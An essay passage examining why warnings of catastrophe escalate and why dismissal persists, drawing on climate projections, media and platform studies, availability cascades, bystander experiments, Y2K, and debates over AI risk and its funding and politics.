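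The UNEP figures help to separate the two explanations. Diplomacy should not get credit for the whole drop from 5 degrees to the 3 or 3.5 degrees of the 2015 pledges, because the first figure comes from a high-end scenario without climate policy and the second assumes that countries keep their pledges. The later fall of about a degree compares one set of pledges with another, so it does not result from the abandonment of RCP8.5. Most of it came from policy and cheaper technology, though some still depends on countries keeping their promises.

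Nordhaus goes too far in the other direction when he says that most worst-case estimates are now 3 degrees or less. UNEP projects 2.8 degrees under existing policies, with a one-in-three chance of more. He is more persuasive when he complains that, as the projections fell, many campaigners moved the threshold for catastrophe from 5 degrees to 3. Bill Gates made the related argument in a 2025 memo that climate change would not end civilisation. The dispute is now more about damage than temperature, and the evidence is mixed. Nordhaus reports that the death rate from extreme weather has fallen by a factor of 25 or more over the past century, mainly because richer societies protect people better. Heat is an exception. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Europe has had more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in three of the last four years, despite its wealth.

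## Why warnings escalate

Most of the overstated climate claims of the 2010s started out as defensible statements with conditions attached, and lost the conditions on the way to the public. RCP8.5, for example, was a high-end scenario that came to be described as "business as usual". This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a claim passes through a researcher, a press officer, a reporter and a campaigner, and each of them keeps the qualification 70 per cent of the time. The qualification then reaches the public only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). People also have reasons to drop qualifications, because a claim without them is shorter and easier to rally people around.

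### The worst case in the study

Modelling a worst case is good practice; engineers, for example, want to know how a dam would behave in a flood they don't expect. In 2022 Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that climate scientists had neglected worst cases, including human extinction, and proposed a research programme on them. According to *Climate Endgame* (2022), a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, newspaper coverage seemed to suggest that "we are actually headed towards a global catastrophe". Readers of that coverage could easily mistake a proposal to study worst cases for a forecast.

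Reporters don't deserve all the blame, because the paper by Kemp's team was gloomier than newer data supported even before journalists covered it. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, objected that the team had cited an analysis based on 2015 data, which put the upper estimate of warming by 2100 at 3.9 degrees. An analysis using 2021 data put it at 2.9. The team had chosen 3 degrees as its marker for extreme climate change, which was within the expected range in the older analysis but just outside it in the newer one. Pielke suspects that the marker influenced which analysis the team cited, though he concedes that only the team knows.

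### Headlines and feeds

The usual explanation for why warnings escalate is commercial. In *Reframing Our World*, Finnegan argues that because advertisers pay news outlets for attention and crises attract it, reputable papers have to adopt the language of crisis to keep their readers. His argument is philosophical and presents no new data, but experiments support a weaker version of it.

The best data on how a headline's wording affects clicks come from Upworthy, an American website famous for its clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these experiments. They discarded those in which the headline did not vary, leaving 12,448 experiments with about 54,000 headlines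 and 205 million views. Because each experiment compared headlines for one story, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

Each additional negative word in a headline of average length, about fifteen words, raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. On average, 1.39 per cent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 per cent, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. Other features of the wording can affect clicks far more. In one experiment all four headlines contained a negative word, yet the best drew two-thirds more clicks than the worst. Still, an editor who keeps testing headlines and choosing the winners will drift towards negative ones without intending to.

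When Robertson and colleagues looked at particular emotions, they found that words associated with sadness raised clicks, but words associated with fear lowered them, though they had predicted the opposite. They suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and reading is private. These results give little support to the idea that frightening headlines win clicks. Upworthy's readers may not be typical, and they clicked less as the site aged, perhaps because they had grown used to its headline tricks.

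Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) found a different pattern on Facebook. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, they classified 6.1 million posts that 97 news organisations in six countries published between January 2020 and April 2024. They estimated that about one post in eight was negative. Negative posts drew about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than the rest, with no clear overall difference in shares. Both results can be right, because Upworthy compared different wordings of one story, while Talaga and colleagues compared different stories. A person may also click on a grim report without wanting to react to it. Neither team looked specifically at claims of catastrophe.

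Platforms also decide which posts people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest posts from accounts those users followed. The selected posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more anxiety (by 0.23). Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected.

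One possible reason warnings escalate is the way social media platforms rank posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) scored posts in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) for the values the posts expressed. X's ranking tended to promote values that the users rated low. It gave some of its largest boosts to posts about the security of society and slightly demoted posts about preserving nature, so an environmental warning may rank higher if it is about collapse than if it is about wildlife. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like", and people often reply to posts they object to. This may explain why the ranking promotes values that users rate low, though Epstein and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly. If it is correct, rebuttals to a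 wildly overstated warning help it reach more people.

Platforms don't seem to reward accuracy either. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compared posts by the same user on each of seven platforms and found that links to lower-quality news sources drew more engagement on all seven.

### Twelve years

Campaigners need people to act now, and a deadline gives them a reason to. The best-known one held that the world had twelve years, counting from 2018, to avert climate catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how it arose. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Nobody can aim at "dangerous", so negotiators gradually replaced it with a temperature limit, first 2 degrees and later 1.5. Scientists then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion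 to the total carbon dioxide emitted, which allowed them to restate the limit as a budget. A budget is easy to turn into a time:

years left = remaining budget ÷ emissions per year.

In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 degrees of warming. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, a rate that would use up this carbon budget in ten years. At half that rate, it would last twenty. The date it runs out therefore depends on future emissions, which countdown clocks tend to obscure.

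The 12-year figure came from a related estimate in the same IPCC report. At the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5 degrees between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after publication. Headline writers left out the 34 and the condition about the current rate. They also presented the date for crossing a temperature limit as the deadline for avoiding catastrophe.

Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the twelve-year deadline both wrong and right. There is a good case for calling it right, because the IPCC found that in scenarios that held warming to about 1.5 degrees, carbon dioxide emissions fell by around 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030. A government that took that goal seriously therefore had about twelve years to make very large cuts. But missing the goal would not bring sudden disaster, because 1.6 degrees is worse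 than 1.5 and better than 1.7.

Scientists also set deadlines. A University of Oxford press release announced that the deadline for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees "has already passed, unless radical climate action is taken". According to the release, then, radical action could still meet the target, but a reader who stops at the comma would think it was too late.

Asayama and colleagues accept that deadlines create urgency, and they link this one to the school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. But they worry that a government facing a deadline may look for ways to extend it, for instance by letting temperatures pass the limit and promising to bring them down later. It might also reflect sunlight back into space to hold temperatures down while emissions continued. These were predictions rather than findings, but the first now looks accurate. In its 2025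 report, UNEP concluded that the world would very probably exceed 1.5 degrees within a decade, and discussed how to return to that level afterwards.

Campaign groups also compete for donations, and donors have more reason to give this month to a cause with twelve years left than to one with fifty. This gives groups a plausible motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Even Nordhaus concludes that conviction sustains catastrophic climate claims more than calculation does. In The New Atlantis' *Did Exxon Make It Rain Today?*, he recounts that consultants hired by environmental groups advised them as early as 2000 that linking climate change to extreme weather did not produce demands for government action. At a 2012 workshop, opinion experts warned that catastrophic messages could backfire. The claims continued, whereas groups that used fear only as a strategy would presumably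 have followed the advice. But a message that repels most of the public could still raise money from the few who donate.

### Forecasts with dates

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed without the predicted disaster.

That poor record is less informative than it looks. As Rode and Fischbeck observe, apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of expired extinction forecasts can contain only failures. The date in a forecast can also be either when the catastrophe will happen or the last chance to prevent it. A forecast that cities would be under water by 2000 was wrong, but the passing of that year proves nothing about a warning that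 2000 was the deadline for preventing floods in 2100. The 48 expired forecasts are good evidence that people who attach dates to catastrophe are overconfident, but much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe is possible.

Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. They infer that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. A scientist who says "possibly, by the end of the century" gets less attention than an activist who says "by 2030". Scientists may respond by presenting a united front, which Rode and Fischbeck think could make the danger seem more serious while undermining the scientists' credibility.

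### Repetition

People also change a warning as they pass it on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people in chains of ten each told the next about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but the sense of risk was preserved better than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already believed. In computer simulations of the process, small biases grew into extreme ones. By the same logic, a group that starts out slightly unconcerned should become complacent as its members pass the message on.

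Bad news has an advantage when a story is unclear. In an experiment described in *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'*, ambiguous events became negative as people retold them. But reassurance can spread faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send their neighbours a signal that a disaster was coming or that all was well. The "safe" signals spread faster whether or not a disaster was coming.

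*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) sets out the most influential theory of how repetition turns into public belief, the availability cascade. The theory starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. The more often they hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, and the more they repeat it. Some people repeat the claim because they assume that others know something and so come to believe it, while others go along with it, whatever they privately think, because they would lose approval by disagreeing.

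The first motive can mislead people even when everyone reasons well. In a simple version of a model that economists developed in the 1990s, a chemical is either dangerous or harmless, with even odds, and each resident of a town has a private hint that is right two times in three. They announce their opinions one at a time. If the first two both say "dangerous", a third resident whose own hint says "harmless" should still say "dangerous", because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so the town learns nothing more from their opinions. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. When the chemical is in fact harmless, a pair will agree on the wrong answer with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and on the right one with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the town ends up in a false panic one time in five. If a hundred residents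 had instead written down their hints and counted them, they would almost never have been wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example of both motives together is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents discovered in the 1970s that they lived beside a buried chemical dump. Suppose two residents call the place dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees in public because he doesn't want to seem stupid or callous. A fourth hears three neighbours agree and becomes sincerely afraid. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", can start this process deliberately by publicising a vivid case. Companies that want limits on lawsuits can do the same by publicising outrageous jury awards.

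Fear of disapproval may help explain why the twelve-year deadline lasted. Asayama and colleagues complained that scientists usually considered it misleading but that most kept silent, and so appeared to endorse it. They attributed the IPCC's own silence to its tradition of neutrality, though scientists were probably also reluctant to correct schoolchildren who repeated the deadline. Scientists could object publicly, as Myles Allen, a lead author on the IPCC report, did.

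The theory of availability cascades appeals to people who doubt a warning. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, called it the most important idea he had come across in twenty years, and introduced it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". Kuran and Sunstein are more even-handed. They write that campaigns to start a cascade often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also write that one part of society may come to agree that global warming is a fraud, and that social pressure can lead most people to dismiss a grave risk. A cascade can spread a belief on little evidence, but the belief may still be true.

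### Does doom sell AI?

The commercial explanation takes an odd form in the case of AI, because some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that make it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says the companies promote a myth of men whose brilliance makes their creations dangerous.

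Critics have proposed two ways in which a company could profit from warning that its own product might end the world. The warning could work as hype, attracting investors and customers by implying that the product is powerful. It could also frighten a government into requiring licences that established companies can afford but newcomers can't.

Some of the record gives people reason to question the sincerity of AI companies' warnings. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks primitive, because of possible misuse, and the decision brought it worldwide publicity. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.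 All three companies went on building larger models, backed by billions of dollars in investment.

The theory that companies issue warnings to scare governments into regulating their rivals fits poorly with how companies responded to proposed rules. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Companies seeking regulation should have welcomed at least some of these rules. The hype theory is consistent with the same evidence, since a company could benefit from a reputation for dangerous power and still fight any rule that cost it money.

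Hype is a poor explanation for warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a similar warning. People who resign may gain attention, and giving up a salary doesn't make their estimates correct, but resigning with a warning is an unlikely way to promote a former employer's product. Ball himself lists earlier warnings from Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", almost ten months before he helped found OpenAI.

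AI companies also have commercial reasons to be reassuring, because fear drives away customers and leads legislators to pass laws. If a company could profit from either message, the profit is weak evidence of why it chose one. Ball partly concedes that the companies are sincere when he writes that the industry now seems to believe its own myth. Companies may well repeat a sincere belief more loudly when it flatters them. But if they do believe it, critics still have to show that the belief is mistaken, which they can't do by showing who benefits from it.

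The simplest explanation for an alarmed warning is that the speaker has thought about the risk and reached a high estimate. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that this was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The estimate itself is frightening, even though Hinton described it mildly and nobody in that exchange had removed a condition or sharpened a headline.

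The public can get a distorted picture even if every speaker is sincere. Suppose a hundred researchers give honest estimates of the risk, ranging from nearly zero to 50 per cent, with most below 10. A television producer who wants a strong interview invites the researcher with the highest estimate. A producer who wants a debate also invites the one with the lowest, and viewers come away believing that experts are evenly divided between predicting catastrophe and seeing no risk.

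## Why dismissal persists

Doubting a warning is often reasonable, but some people keep doubting despite good evidence, and others never look at the evidence. Money is part of the reason, though most of the other causes don't involve bad faith.

### Interest

In November 2015, the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell published *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, a study of the organisations that cast doubt on climate science. He compiled data on a network of 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations (Shelton, 2015, *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion*). He also collected every text those organisations had produced about the climate from 1993 to 2013. There were 40,785 of these, including press releases, policy statements and blog articles (World Economic Forum, 2015).

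Farrell used a computer to sort this material into topics by which words tended to appear together. He then compared groups that had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with groups that had not. Certain themes became more prominent among the funded groups, such as the ideas that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide has benefits. The funded groups' messages were also linked, and *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015), a blog post on the study, points out that Farrell found no such network among the groups without corporate money.

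The comparison can't show that the money changed what anyone wrote, because a company that wants to spread doubt will look for a think tank that already has doubts, which would produce the same pattern. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study of similar texts, describes the link as a correlation, and its test of which donors were associated with which claims had only 14 observations. But a donor can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, since a sceptic with a salary and a press office will publish more than one without them.

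Company records are better evidence of intent. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a 2024 review, describes documents from lawsuits and freedom of information requests which show that ExxonMobil, Shell, Peabody Energy and others spent decades misrepresenting the risks of climate change through trade associations and front organisations. The review also reports that 130 of the 141 books of environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005 had links to conservative think tanks.

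In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, asked whether people could promote doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, for political ends. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary of his paper for the institute, he reported only hints of this among technology companies at the time, and far less than on climate change. But he forecast that a campaign to promote such doubt could be very successful, partly because arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet are so hard to settle.

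Political money has since entered the debate. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network built around super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

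The network's aim differs from what Baum had in mind. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes that aim as light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A donor could want that and still think superintelligence is close and dangerous. The industry's money is also divided. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, campaigns for stronger safeguards. In the year's biggest fight, it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

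If the spending was meant to make regulation unpopular, it has achieved little. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the donors had realised how unpopular AI had become. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, is the part of the operation that most resembles the tobacco industry's old methods. It campaigns against stricter regulation, presents the industry's agenda as a popular cause and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money.

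On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). He was contradicting much of the industry. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development, and they and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm.

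Trump's allies attribute the warnings to the money behind them. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), his adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". This reverses Farrell's argument but has the same weakness, because the funders may have found people who were already worried. It is just as hard to say how far money shaped Trump's own view. Citation Needed counts $42 million in contributions to him from AI industry sources in the 2026 election cycle. Basu also lists attractions of dismissal that don't depend on donations, including a race with China, a booming stock market and opposition from experts.

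Two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, he and the chief executives of the leading companies agreed on voluntary standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Trump's dismissal of the danger therefore did not prevent voluntary measures, though Congress has yet to make any of them compulsory.

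### Dislike of the remedy

*Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a review of research on American climate politics, traces the habit of attacking the science behind environmental rules to the 1980s. After the Reagan administration attacked the rules directly and provoked a backlash, opponents of the rules concluded that it was safer to undermine the evidence for them. They did this as a tactic, but many people seem to do something similar without planning it.

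James Inhofe, a US senator who dismissed global warming, told the broadcaster Rachel Maddow in 2012 that he had thought it "must be true until I found out what it would cost".

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, called this "solution aversion" and tested it in experiments in 2014. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees over the century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans who read about regulation, 22 per cent believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the market remedy. The choice of remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

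Campbell and Kay found the same habit on the left when they asked about violent burglaries instead. People who favoured gun control thought these burglaries were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The cost of a remedy doesn't affect how much the planet will warm, so doubting the warming because of the remedy looks like wishful thinking. More charitably, a Republican who hears a warning paired with a proposed tax may suspect that the speaker wanted the tax first and then looked for a reason. Trump made a similar inference when he pointed out that the people calling for limits on AI had also warned about climate change. It is a weak argument about AI, but people do have to judge whom to trust, and the percentages don't show whether respondents distrusted the messenger or disliked the remedy. Respondents also answered just after reading a short text, and the effect may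 not last. On either reading, a warning will meet less disbelief if it comes with a remedy that its audience can accept.

### Company

People also stay calm because the people around them are calm. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it within six minutes. Ten others each sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who had instructions to glance at the smoke, shrug and go on writing. Only one of the ten reported it, while the rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the form.

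In a further eight sessions, three real students sat together. If each had been as ready to act as a student alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent.

Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. The students who had stayed put said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it might be "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They did not say they had been following the others.

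Each student had looked to the others for a clue while trying to appear unconcerned, so they all saw unconcerned faces. This closely resembles an availability cascade, except that the students were copying calm rather than alarm.

The effect is much weaker when the danger is obvious, as it is in a fight but not when people see thin smoke. In a 2019 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten of them.

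Warnings about AI are more like smoke than a fire alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, cited the experiment with students in a smoke-filled room in a 2017 essay on why there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know at once that they won't look foolish if they leave. He expected researchers to keep calling advanced AI remote until very late, because no single event would make it socially safe to say otherwise. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021 that people often act on risks without an alarm, as evidence builds up and they argue about it. The experiment supports her in one respect, since three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke without an alarm, and someone reading about a risk at home is also alone.

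### Professional caution

The people best placed to notice a slow danger are usually specialists, who have their own reasons to understate it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and pointed to official projections that had proved too mild. In 2001 the IPCC's central projection was that the sea would at first rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because the scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The IPCC stated this omission, but a reader who saw only the range would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

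Unequal penalties can produce this bias even in honest people. Suppose a scientist suffers three times as much embarrassment for each centimetre a sea-level forecast is too high as for each centimetre it is too low. The scientist can then minimise expected embarrassment by publishing a level that the sea has a three-in-four chance of exceeding. The real penalties are hard to measure, but critics accuse scientists of alarmism more readily than of excessive calm.

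The bias is far from universal. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 historical projections of the world's average temperature and found no systematic tendency to run too high or too low. Restraint seems to matter most in the least settled areas of the science, such as ice sheets, where some of the worst outcomes also lie.

Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that caution affects what scientists study as well as what they publish. They cite word counts showing that IPCC reports mention warming of 3 degrees or more less often than its likelihood justifies, and that this mismatch has tended to grow. They give several reasons besides the fear of seeming dramatic. The Paris Agreement drew attention to 1.5 and 2 degrees, and hotter worlds are harder to model because they are further from anything on record. Some researchers also worry that talk of extremes will make the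 public fatalistic. Beard and Kemp think poor work fills the gap left by this neglect, including speculative doom-mongering and economic models that are far too simple.

There may well have been too much climate research on extreme emissions and too little on extreme consequences. Much of the alarming research uses RCP8.5, a high-end emissions scenario. In 2022 Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie argued, in response to the earlier paper by Kemp's team, that the literature already relied too much on implausible futures. But a researcher can use RCP8.5 to model wheat yields without asking what happens if a bad harvest, a closed port and a border war coincide. Beard and Kemp say that studies of such combinations are rare.

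AI researchers have had a different reason for restraint. In the 1960s and again in the 1980s, governments funded their field generously because of grand promises, then cut the money when the promises failed. Baum thought in 2018 that some researchers appeared to be professing doubts about superintelligence to protect the field's reputation and funding. That motive has presumably weakened, since researchers no longer have to prove that AI works.

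### Past false alarms

People also dismiss warnings of catastrophe because earlier ones did not come true. The political scientist John Mueller has argued for decades that Americans exaggerate threats to their security. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI at the end of a century of failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international politics, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

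Mueller thinks today's alarmists have been more careful than Morgenthau. He complains that a forecaster who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade can never be proved wrong. If everyone is still here in 2036, the forecaster can claim to have been "90 percent right".

Other writers use longer lists of false alarms. Marc Hyden, in the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, starts with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the end of time for December 2012. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", all of them wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along the same lines.

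How much a list of failed predictions proves depends on which predictions it includes. The Mayan calendar was never evidence of anything, so its failure is no reason to doubt a forecast that rests on evidence. Morgenthau's failure is more instructive, because he was an expert who reasoned carefully and was still far too sure. It should count against anyone who says that AI will certainly destroy humanity, but much less against someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent.

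Mueller is right that survival wouldn't refute a forecast of 10 per cent, but it wouldn't do much to confirm a sceptic's forecast either. Suppose a reader thinks a researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that the researcher was right falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.899). Readers therefore have to judge both forecasters mainly on their reasons and on any predictions they make for the years in between.

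Rode and Fischbeck's point that nobody survives to record an extinction applies here too. Imagine a thousand planets that each face ten dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On about 349 of the planets, people would survive all ten. An essayist on any of those planets could describe the ten dangers as false alarms and advise readers not to worry about the eleventh.

This defence doesn't cover most of Mueller's examples. A third world war would very probably have left survivors to write about it, so its absence is evidence against those who were certain it was coming.

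### The preparedness paradox and the year-2000 bug

Some predicted disasters never happen because people act on the warnings, which then look mistaken. This is known as the preparedness paradox. Mueller comes close to conceding this when he agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". A society rarely makes that decision unless somebody has raised the alarm.

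The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900 and might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s searching their software for such dates, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little broke when 2000 arrived, and many people concluded that the experts had made the problem up.

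The bug was real, however, and it did harm where people missed it. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield used a program that estimated a pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome partly from her age. From January 2000 the program got the ages wrong. By the time staff noticed in May, 154 women had received incorrect results.

The quiet New Year's Day of 2000 could not settle whether the Y2K repairs had been worth it, because a quiet day was almost equally likely whether the repairs had averted a real danger or experts had invented it. Suppose the repairs cut the chance of widespread breakdown from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. A quiet day was then 99 per cent likely, compared with 100 per cent if the danger was invented.

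Looking at people who didn't prepare can show whether preparation averted a disaster or the threat was exaggerated. The Australian economist John Quiggin did this for the Y2K bug in a 2005 paper. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and so had many small businesses, yet they suffered few serious failures. Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary and that repairing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

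His comparison isn't perfectly fair, because countries that spent less often depended less on old mainframe computers, and they benefited from corrections American software companies had already made. It is still strong evidence against the predictions of general collapse, since places that had barely prepared should have collapsed first. Banks and power companies had good reason to check their systems, but the owner of a small shop with one recent computer could probably have waited to see what happened.

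Too many false alarms also lead people to stop listening. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place and over time. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to test whether, other things being equal, tornadoes that struck the mainland United States from 1986 to 2004 did more harm where recent warnings had been less reliable.

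Simmons and Sutter found that when the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more. They estimated that this harm was about equal to the benefit of giving people more time to take shelter. The weather service therefore could not save lives simply by warning more often, because it would catch more tornadoes but also issue more false alarms.

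This is the best evidence that overwarning can cause deaths, though it applies only loosely to existential risk. A household in Oklahoma learns within the hour whether a tornado warning was false and may hear dozens of them in a lifetime, but nobody has that sort of experience with superintelligence. The tornado figures also don't support ignoring warnings, because spending half an hour in the cellar is well worth it even if three warnings in four are false.

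### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

People who accept that a danger is real may still argue against every measure to reduce it. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found the same three arguments recurring in two centuries of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state. Opponents said that a reform would make the problem worse, change nothing, or endanger something people already valued. Hirschman called these arguments perversity, futility and jeopardy.

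All three arguments are common in the climate debate. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued from perversity in 2008 when he said that if governments promise to tighten climate policy later, the owners of oil and coal will sell them faster now, so emissions will rise. Marco Rubio argued from futility when he remarked that America is not a planet. Trump argued from jeopardy in 2017 when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, citing a forecast that the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025.

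Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House's AI task force, used two of the arguments Hirschman described, perversity and futility, in a single interview about AI. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rules based on a fixed state of knowledge would have "unintended consequences", which suggests perversity. He also argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, which is futility. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, since a law that is obsolete on arrival should have few consequences of any kind. Hirschman noticed the same conflict in much older debates.

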